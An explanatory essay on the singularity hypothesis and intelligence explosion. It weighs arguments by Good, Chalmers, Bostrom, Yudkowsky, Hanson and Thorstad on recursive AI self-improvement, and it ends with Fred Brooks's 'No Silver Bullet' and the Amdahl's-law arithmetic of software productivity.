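# The singularity hypothesis and the argument from complexity: could AI improve itself suddenly?

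## What is the singularity hypothesis, and what would count as an intelligence explosion?

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that once machines can design better machines, their abilities will grow at an accelerating rate and soon far exceed those of people. This growth is usually called an "intelligence explosion". "Singularity" loosely means the period of upheaval the explosion would bring, though in mathematics it has the stricter meaning of a quantity reaching infinity at a finite date. One long-standing objection is that technology, especially software, is too complicated for sudden gains. Its best-known source is Fred Brooks's 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", which was about programmers' productivity, not the singularity.

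As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

### Where the word came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines in this remark.

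The idea of runaway machine intelligence has a separate origin. A timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1959 and again in his widely quoted 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and expected such machines to design all later ones. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

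Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to the idea of an intelligence explosion. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first use of the word in print. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that von Neumann had apparently still been thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought such intelligence might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he thought that what followed would be nearly impossible to foresee.

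The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave "singularity" its widest meaning. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats all technology as an evolutionary process in which each stage supplies the tools for the next. Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculating machines and found that the doubling time had fallen from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and to one year by the time he wrote. His singularity is the nearly vertical part of such a curve. He wrote that it looks like a rupture to people today but that the growth rates stay finite, and he expected humans to keep up by merging with their machines.

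Kurzweil, Vinge and Good did not all predict the same event. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted predictions of a singularity into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), an "event horizon" beyond which prediction fails (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). He argued that the strong versions contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's smooth curves to 2099 assumes that the world after superhuman AI is predictable and that such AI would not disturb the curves. The difference between the schools also affects what counts as evidence. A slowdown in chip progress would badly damage Kurzweil's case but would damage Good's much less, because Good's argument depends on a feedback loop rather than any particular historical trend.

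### Good's argument, step by step

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the reasoning that Good had compressed into a few lines. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can. If people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
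4. That better machine can design a better one still, and so on down the line.
5. Machine intelligence will therefore explode, and leave human intelligence far behind.

Most of this is hard to dispute once someone has built the first machine. The last step, from "can design a better machine" to "explosion", needs defending because an endless series of improvements can produce only a small total gain. In Chalmers's example, a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine improves on the one before, but none is ever more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

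To rule this out, the argument must assume that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this a proportionality thesis, and regards it as the most crucial assumption and the most promising place to resist the argument. Apart from diminishing returns, it could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not necessarily better designers.

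The five steps also don't include a timescale. A series of machines that each took thirty years to build would satisfy them all up to the word "explode". Chalmers also assumes that machines more intelligent than people will run on much faster hardware, and even then he claims only that far greater intelligence will follow "within decades". A forecast of anything faster needs its own argument about how long each round takes.

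### Compute, algorithms and the ways AI can improve AI

"Recursive self-improvement" means that AI contributes to the design of better AI, which contributes more in turn. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. On this usage, recursive self-improvement can be under way without any explosion.

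The process depends mainly on compute and algorithms. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into ability, so improvements in one multiply the effect of the other. Suppose an AI system can do the work of a human researcher. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to run it, the same chips can run twice as many of these AI researchers, which can then look for the next improvement.

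Ord lists several routes, which fall into three groups:

- **Software.** AI can make pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, cheaper or more effective. It can fine-tune a model, which means adjusting the numbers inside it after that first stage. It can also rewrite the harness, the program around a model that connects it to tools and organizes its work.
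- **Chip design.** AI can draw up better chips for existing factories to make.
- **Chip production.** AI can develop new tools and processes for making faster chips.

These routes differ greatly in speed. Ord estimates that redesigning a harness can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the light-based process that prints the finest chip features, takes decades. Harness redesign is the quickest loop but also one of the weakest, because the model itself never changes and will probably find some improvements to its harness and then run out of them.

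An intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms alone, with chips and human staff held fixed, is called a "software intelligence explosion". It is the most likely kind to be sudden because it would not have to wait for new factories. The difficulty of software also matters most for this kind.

AI labour can grow without AI becoming more intelligent. Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion, in which machines think ever faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which they think better, and notes that either could in principle happen without the other. Vinge illustrated this with a dog's mind run at very high speed, which might not reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. Many recent models track the efficiency of AI systems because efficiency is easier to measure. Ord observes that these models strictly describe a "labour explosion". He treats it as a lower bound,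 since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### How fast is "explosive"?

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so the doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of the last kind in 1985, which Ord retells. In his example, computer speeds double every two years, and at some point AI takes over the work of doubling them. After the first doubling, the digital researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years. The table compares this with two slower patterns that also double in the first two years.

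| Pattern | Start | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 4 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 0.5 a year | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 11 |
| Exponential: doubles every two years | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Faster than exponential: each doubling takes half as long as the last | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite | – |

Two years of data would not be enough to distinguish these patterns. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord points out that if a measure of ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, it would eventually overtake any exponential but still be finite at every date.

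Hardly anyone expects AI's abilities to become literally infinite. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for a literal infinity, and that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment below the post that human population had done so over the long run, with growth rates climbing from 0.001 percent a year to 1 percent. Christiano was right about the history, but that pattern did not last. A well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite human population by 2026, as Thorstad (2022) recounts in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, and growth slowed long before then. People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept all this, because they need faster-than-exponential growth to last only long enough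 to produce a very large gain in ability.

Chalmers counts a system as superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Exponential growth would not necessarily reach that level soon. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent growth a year, and twenty years even with doubling every two years. He therefore thinks most proponents expect faster growth, and cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. The transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI is called "takeoff". Bostrom calls it fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years.

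All of these figures depend on a scale for measuring intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but Ord notes that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers suggests avoiding a general measure by looking at a specific ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. The question is then whether that ability keeps growing, and whether the abilities people care about grow with it.

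An intelligence explosion here means a self-sustaining acceleration in machine ability, caused by machines improving their successors. The rate of progress has to keep rising for some time, and AI's own contribution has to cause the rise. Fast progress at a steady rate does not qualify, even if it follows a single jump from a slower rate.

### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about the singularity often slide between four claims:

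1. AI reaches human level.
2. AI speeds up AI research.
3. That speed-up feeds itself, so that each gain helps to bring about the next.
4. The result is sudden for society.

One can accept some of these and reject others. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth improbable. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and argues only against the growth that is supposed to follow.

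AI can now contribute to AI research. When Walsh wrote, he could still object that deep learning had not improved itself and that every advance in its algorithms had come from human effort. Since then, AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic operation of neural networks. Ord cites this 2022 result, along with the use of models to help write the code of new AI systems. The laboratories would have to measure how much this speeds up their research.

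A speed-up can feel sudden without being self-reinforcing. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and the multiple never rose again, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace. Society might find that very hard to absorb, though it would not be an intelligence explosion as defined above. Conversely, a feedback loop that ran through chip factories could still leave people years to adjust between rounds.

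The argument from complexity mainly challenges the claim that each speed-up in AI research would lead to further speed-ups. If every improvement makes the next one harder to find, AI may match people and greatly speed up research without causing runaway acceleration. The argument counts against sudden change only to the extent that the suddenness depends on this feedback.

Vinge himself described a more drastic version in 1993, when he imagined how the singularity might fail to happen. In his scenario, progress in hardware would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the complex design work needed to sustain it. The world would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". Complexity would prevent AI from speeding up research at all. This strong version is difficult to defend now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The current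 dispute is whether AI can get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

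## Why do some people expect an explosion, and how good are their arguments?

Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion from a principle about design ability, Bostrom from a ratio of effort to resistance, and Yudkowsky from the record of human evolution. Two critics have answered them at length. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could get far ahead of everyone else, and Thorstad doubts that very fast growth would last.

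### Does more intelligence bring better design?

Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into three stages: people build AI as intelligent as an average human, someone extends it beyond the most intelligent human, and that system leads to superintelligence. He adds the condition that no "defeater" intervenes, meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go on.

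The second stage requires only a modest assumption. Chalmers expects developers to reach human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning. Copying a human brain ever more accurately would not be such a method, because even a perfect copy would be no more intelligent than the original. The third stage depends on the proportionality thesis, the assumption that design ability increases in proportion to intelligence.

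Chalmers only has to assume that, within some class of AI systems, each generation can design a successor that is better by a fixed ratio, and that this continues until superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence and each generation gains 10 percent, 49 generations would be enough.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink with each step. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers pointed out that his argument specifies a minimum size for each step. That is correct, but someone still has to show that real systems would keep taking steps of that size.

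Chalmers's evidence for this is brief. He thinks a 10 percent gain would probably lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10 percent. He writes that among humans, fairly small differences in design capacity seem to have large effects. For example, Alan Turing's work led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important.

Thorstad makes two objections to the Turing example. First, the example covers a single, favourable moment, because easy discoveries are most plentiful in a field's early years. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but still could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but the example would still fail, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design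 anything.

Both objections undermine the example as evidence for the proportionality thesis, but they don't show that the thesis is false. Chalmers had called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on the thesis.

A teacher in the audience at one of his talks offered a more damaging parody. Suppose a "superteacher" is someone whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually stop the process. AI designers might escape those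 limits by changing the machine itself, but that is a claim about AI in particular, and Good's original argument does nothing to establish it.

Chalmers also has a fallback argument that does not depend on proportionality. Even if intelligence levelled off, machines could become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. That would be dramatic enough, but it would require research to move as fast as the researchers' thinking.

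### Effort against resistance

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the speed of progress as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The ratio of the two is close to a definition, and few people would dispute it. People disagree about how the two terms change as AI improves.

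Suppose optimization power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps slowly. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate of growth is proportional to *I*², and intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time. Bostrom used the second assumption to get his thousandfold rise within 18 months. Ord finds that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply.

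Bostrom uses the history of computing to explain why he expects recalcitrance, a system's resistance to improvement, to fall. He supposes that before AI contributes much to its own design, people apply a roughly constant effort and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. He considers this roughly in line with software advances and Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip capacity about every two years. If constant effort produces larger and larger gains, each unit of gain must take less and less effort. The system then takes over the work, and its effort grows while recalcitrance falls.

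Thorstad replies that neither supposition fits the historical record. The effort was not constant, since economists estimate that doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Nor did intelligence rise in step with chip capacity. With both suppositions corrected, recalcitrance has been rising, and Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth. This is Thorstad's most damaging criticism, because he removes the factual basis for Bostrom's fastest scenario rather than just asking for more evidence.

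Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. If the first human-level AI were a copy of a human brain, engineers could quickly simplify it to run faster. An AI could also absorb far more text, such as the whole Library of Congress, and move to larger or faster hardware. Thorstad finds these suggestions plausible but sees no reason why such gains should continue for long, and he notes that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns from improving brain copies. He also replies that humanity already has all the knowledge in the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. This last reply is weak, because no single person has read more than a tiny part of the library.

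Bostrom also suggested that we might be one software insight away from superintelligence, or that progress might jump once an AI's general reasoning became good enough for it to improve itself. Thorstad objects that this merely restates the hope of an explosion. He is right that Bostrom needs evidence, but the lack of it doesn't rule out a sudden jump.

Bostrom's argument is stronger if it rests on the numerator, optimization power. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of the chapter, also thought the case for low recalcitrance was weak. The reader wrote that spare hardware and unread text could each give only a one-time boost, and that developers had probably used up both already. The reader concluded that the argument for fast growth had to rest on a huge increase in optimization power, and thought Bostrom intended this. Thorstad's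 correction does not refute this version. If AI researchers become cheap and numerous enough, optimization power can grow faster than recalcitrance, and progress can speed up even though every step is harder than the last.

### What evolution suggests about returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described the issue as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grew if the average number of neutrons that resulted from one neutron, *k*, was above 1, and died away if it was below 1.

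Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he intended no argument by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. But the example does show that the speed of a feedback loop depends on its delays as well as its returns.

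| Return on reinvestment | Argument for it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 ("fizzle") | Steady gains in performance need exponentially more computing power | Self-improvement soon peters out |
| Slightly above 1 ("combustion") | The world economy is full of inventive people and has grown roughly exponentially, and one AI would be a small part of it | Growth speeds up gradually, and people have some chance to react |
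| Well above 1, with little delay ("explosion") | Human ancestors became much more intelligent without needing exponentially more evolution, and an AI could also redesign its own mind | One AI quickly pulls far ahead |

Yudkowsky defends the third. He expects an AI to favour improvements that pay off quickly, even small ones. An investment that grows by 0.1% every hour compounds to more than 6,000 times the stake in a year, far better than one that returns 100 times the stake after the same year. He therefore expects an AI to rewrite its software before it waits for new chip factories.

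Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is the evolution of the human brain. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. Yudkowsky grants that other fossils could give other intervals, so he adds that brain size grew linearly or slightly faster over the whole period. He also argues that if returns had fallen sharply, other species would have had time to catch up. Millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest, whereas humans have no close rival in intelligence.

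One could answer that natural selection for better brains grew stronger over time, which hid the rising difficulty of improving them. Yudkowsky responds with a result from population genetics. A mutation that improves fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has a 2 percent chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations. With a 0.1 percent advantage, the chance is 0.2 percent and the time is about 18,000 generations. So if the benefit of each mutation had shrunk very far, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

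Yudkowsky concludes from this that evolution, though slow and without foresight, got steady returns from improving brains. He argues that an AI working on itself would get better at making improvements as it went, so it would make the same kind of gains at increasing speed. He expects any self-improving system either to get stuck early or to break through into rapid growth, with little in between.

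The evolutionary record is good evidence against one version of the "fizzle" argument, the claim that every step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, because human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains. The record is much weaker evidence about machines. Yudkowsky himself says that the difficulty of improving minds is almost certainly different for evolution, human engineers and AI. Part of the human advantage over chimpanzees may also be a one-time gain from learning to accumulate knowledge. And there is a selection effect, because only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to study the record.

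The record also stops at the human level. Beyond that, Yudkowsky relies on signs that there is plenty of room for improvement. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and scientists spend years in school and then exchange ideas through slow speech. These shortcomings make it likely that much better minds are possible, but we can't infer from them how quickly anyone could build one.

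### One project or the whole economy?

According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, Yudkowsky originally expected a "fast, local increase in capability" over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". "Local" meant that one AI would become far more capable than anything else in the world. By 2013 he was less definite about speed, and allowed that an AI might spend months or years improving itself before it became superintelligent.

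Hanson mainly disputed the local part. He and Yudkowsky debated it in blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improved tools to itself, use them to make still better ones, and stay hidden until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

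He noted that tools help to improve other tools all the time, and that sometimes a group of them improves very quickly. Such bursts usually run out. He counted no more than three in all of human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and who led a team that did so for years. In 1968 the team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext. The team understood better than almost anyone where computing was going and used its own tools to make better tools. Yet it never became radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

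Hanson argued that effective tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as crucial ideas, and he did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea. In his view, the small insights usually build up across a large community of makers and users. If the same is true of AI, no single discovery will put one project too far ahead for the others to catch up. Leaks strengthen this argument because they let competitors copy more of the leader's methods.

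Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the important difference was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. In his 2013 report, he argued that people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but never in larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. Engelbart's team had better tools each year but the same kind of brains. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would build on their successes any more than human teams of toolmakers do.

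Yudkowsky has identified a real difference between the two cases, since an AI that improves its own algorithms changes the researcher as well as the tools. But this does not refute Hanson's objection. If better AI requires thousands of separate improvements, a faster researcher must still find them all, and rivals with similar AI will be finding them too. Hanson's history is also limited evidence, because one failed project cannot show that every such project must fail, particularly when the new one differs in the way Yudkowsky thinks is decisive.

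Hanson still expected rapid change. According to Yudkowsky, he had forecast in 1998 that machine intelligence would make the world economy double in between a month and a year. Even if he is right that no project would take over, society could still face an enormous upheaval, with many winners instead of one.

He was similarly unimpressed by Chalmers's paper, and called its conclusion too weak to be significant, arguing that rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years, far too few to open a gap like that between a human and a mouse. He doubted that cultural development would be fast enough either.

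### Would the growth last?

Besides his objections to Chalmers and Bostrom, Thorstad gives five general reasons to doubt the singularity hypothesis. He targets a strong version, in which intelligence keeps growing at an accelerating rate until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says these reasons place a burden on the hypothesis's supporters to give strong arguments for it, but don't show that such growth is physically impossible.

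Thorstad argues that growth as fast and sustained as the hypothesis requires would be extraordinary, so the hypothesis starts with a low probability and needs very good evidence. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, disagreed, pointing out that the growth rate of the world economy has itself risen over the long run. The commenter did not find it extraordinary to suppose that this would roughly continue. Thorstad's example of human population shows how such patterns can break. How much evidence the hypothesis needs depends largely on which of these precedents one uses, though a low initial probability can't refute it in either case.

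His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back, so the easy fish are caught first. He argues that using machines as researchers would not change this, because the difficulty lies in the problems, not in the researchers. Even a small decline in research productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

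The same commenter accepted the premise but denied that it was enough to refute the hypothesis. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the rate at which AI does research. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last. Thorstad acknowledges that many models favourable to a singularity already include declining research productivity. To refute the hypothesis this way, he would have to show that productivity falls faster than research effort grows, and he does not.

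The third objection is that bottlenecks limit acceleration. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be made faster and the rest cannot, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Thorstad suspects that some software may already be near its best possible performance, and he notes that mines, power supplies and factories will not suddenly become thousands of times more efficient. A necessary step that could never be sped up would rule out unlimited acceleration. Thorstad gives good reason to expect such steps, but he doesn't show how much of AI research they would hold back, and even his own example allows a tenfold increase in speed.

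The fourth reason is physical. Chips overheat if they use too much energy, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Physical limits rule out literally infinite growth, but those limits could still be very high, and Chalmers thinks the human brain is probably nowhere near them. Most of Thorstad's examples also concern chip manufacturing, so they are less directly relevant to an explosion driven by software.

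Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, though few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

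But this result depends on the scale, as the earlier example of chess ratings showed. Still, Thorstad is right that supporters who pick a scale on which the curve rises steeply must also show that a gain on that scale brings a matching gain in the ability to design AI. Neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has shown this.

The commenter's case for an explosion doesn't depend on measuring intelligence. If AI research lowers the cost of a year's worth of research work quickly enough, the total amount of such work could grow faster than exponentially. AI would then do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people do, even if no single system was orders of magnitude more intelligent. Thorstad's fifth reason has little force against this claim, but his points about bottlenecks and ideas becoming harder to find still apply.

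In another exchange below *Summary*, about how long explosive growth must last, a reader asked why a few days would not be enough. The answer was that a short burst would resemble the rise in population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when humans stop being the most intelligent agents, however long growth continues after that. This view requires much less growth than the hypothesis that Thorstad attacks.

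Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version of 2024. The later word fits his arguments better. But he still writes there that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which is too strong, because showing that its proponents haven't met their burden of proof doesn't show that it is false.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophical critics, grants that the most extreme takeoff scenarios are highly improbable. But it defends as credible the idea that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the abilities of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, by enough to matter for safety. Such a change would not have to continue through many orders of magnitude, so most of Thorstad's case does not refute it.

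## What did Fred Brooks argue in "No Silver Bullet"?

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks rests on arithmetic that Fred Brooks used in 1986 to work out how much programmers could gain from better tools. Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina who had earlier worked at IBM, did this in "No Silver Bullet", a paper he wrote for a conference in Dublin.

The title refers to the legend that only a silver bullet can kill a werewolf. Brooks wrote that an ordinary software project can turn into "a monster of missed schedules, blown budgets, and flawed products". Managers wanted an invention that would make software costs fall as fast as hardware costs.

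### What he claimed

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) claimed that no single development in technology or management promised a tenfold improvement in software productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. A tenfold gain in ten years means doubling about every three years. By Brooks's figures, hardware's performance for the price had risen a millionfold in 30 years, doubling every 18 months. He considered hardware the exception, since no other technology in history had improved so fast.

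Brooks still thought software would improve, writing that "there is no royal road, but there is a road." He expected the many innovations already under way to produce a tenfold gain together, if people worked steadily to develop and spread them.

Brooks also thought the nature of software made it unlikely that anyone would ever find a silver bullet. He said programmers could never expect twofold gains every two years. His ten-year forecast expired in 1996, so anyone who applies the essay to AI today is relying on these broader claims and his reasons for them.

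### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks used Aristotle's terms "essential" and "accidental" to classify the difficulties of software. Essential difficulties are inherent in the nature of software, while accidental ones come from how people currently produce it and can be removed with better languages, machines or tools. Brooks later explained that by "accidental" he meant something closer to "incidental", not "by chance".

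Brooks argued that the essence of a program is a set of interlocking concepts: the data, the relationships among them, the algorithms, and the ways in which functions call one another. These stay the same whatever language the programmer uses. For a payroll program, someone has to decide what the company owes a worker whose night shift runs into a public holiday, and how that rule fits with the ones for overtime and sick pay. Those decisions are essential work, while putting the rule into a programming language and waiting for the computer to run it are accidental. Brooks believed that the hard part was specifying, designing and testing the concepts.

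Brooks argued that the biggest past gains in software productivity had all come from removing accidental difficulties. High-level languages let programmers think about operations and data instead of the machine's bits and registers, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain. Time-sharing, which gave many users quick access to one computer, saved programmers from losing their train of thought while they waited for results. But Brooks saw a natural limit to each gain. Once a computer responds in less than about a tenth of a second, for example, people do not notice any further improvement.

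### Why he thought software would stay hard

Brooks named four essential properties of software: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility.

Software is complex because nearly all its parts are different. A tower block repeats the same window hundreds of times, but programmers merge similar pieces of code into one. A larger program therefore has more kinds of parts, and because the parts interact, complexity grows faster than size. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, while a hundred can form 4,950. Nobody can list every state a large program might get into, so some unforeseen states cause failures or security holes.

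Steve Lukasik, a reader trained in physics, objected that "complex" things often turn out to follow simple laws. Physicists, for example, used the kinetic theory to explain the seemingly hopeless disorder of molecules in a gas. Brooks answered in a follow-up chapter, *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* (1995), that a statistical description is not enough for software, because someone must specify every detail exactly. This is a good answer for a payroll program but a weaker one for neural networks, because nobody specifies the numbers inside them one by one.

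Brooks used "conformity" to mean that software has to fit systems and institutions that many people designed. A payroll program must follow the tax code and produce files in a format the bank accepts. Physicists can hope to find simple principles behind complex phenomena, but Brooks saw no reason to expect them in rules that people had made up. Redesigning the program alone could not remove those rules.

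Software also has to keep changing. Users who like a program find new uses for it and ask for more functions, and a successful program outlives the computer it was written for. Programmers have to update the payroll program for new tax laws as well as new disks and printers. Car makers, by contrast, put most of their changes into later models and rarely recall the cars they have sold.

Finally, software is invisible. A floor plan helps an architect and a client spot contradictions and omissions, but a program has no shape in space. Separate diagrams can show the order in which steps run, how data move, and which parts depend on which, but they do not combine into a single clear picture. In *Biting the Silver Bullet* (1992), a reply to Brooks, the computer scientist David Harel thought that good diagrams could greatly improve how engineers think. Brooks largely agreed, and said he had meant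 only that no single diagram captures a whole design.

Conformity and changeability come from the world outside the program, so they would burden any designer. But complexity and invisibility cause trouble partly because of human limits. Brooks's examples include team members who misunderstand one another, new staff who must learn the whole system, and designers who cannot picture its structure. These problems might be much smaller for a machine with a larger memory and no need for meetings, a possibility Brooks did not discuss.

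### The nine-tenths test

Brooks based his limit on what he called the productivity equation:

$$\text{time of task} = \sum_i (\text{frequency})_i \times (\text{time})_i$$

The time a job takes is the sum, over every kind of step, of how many times the step occurs multiplied by how long it takes. Speeding up one kind of step reduces only that step's share of the total. Brooks therefore asked how much of programmers' effort was still accidental. He reasoned that even removing all of the accidental effort would not bring a tenfold gain unless it made up more than nine-tenths of the total.

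Computer scientists know this principle as Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job can never save more than the time that part took. Suppose that accidental work takes up a share *a* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, while essential work becomes *e* times faster. The gain for the whole job is then:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{a}{s} + \dfrac{1-a}{e}}$$

The table applies this to a 40-hour job that is half accidental and half essential.

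| Change | Accidental hours | Essential hours | Total hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 40 | 1× |
| Accidental work 20 times faster | 1 | 20 | 21 | 1.9× |
| Accidental work removed | 0 | 20 | 20 | 2× |
| Accidental work 20 times faster, essential work 3 times faster | 1 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2× |
| Accidental work 20 times faster, essential work 6.7 times faster | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10× |

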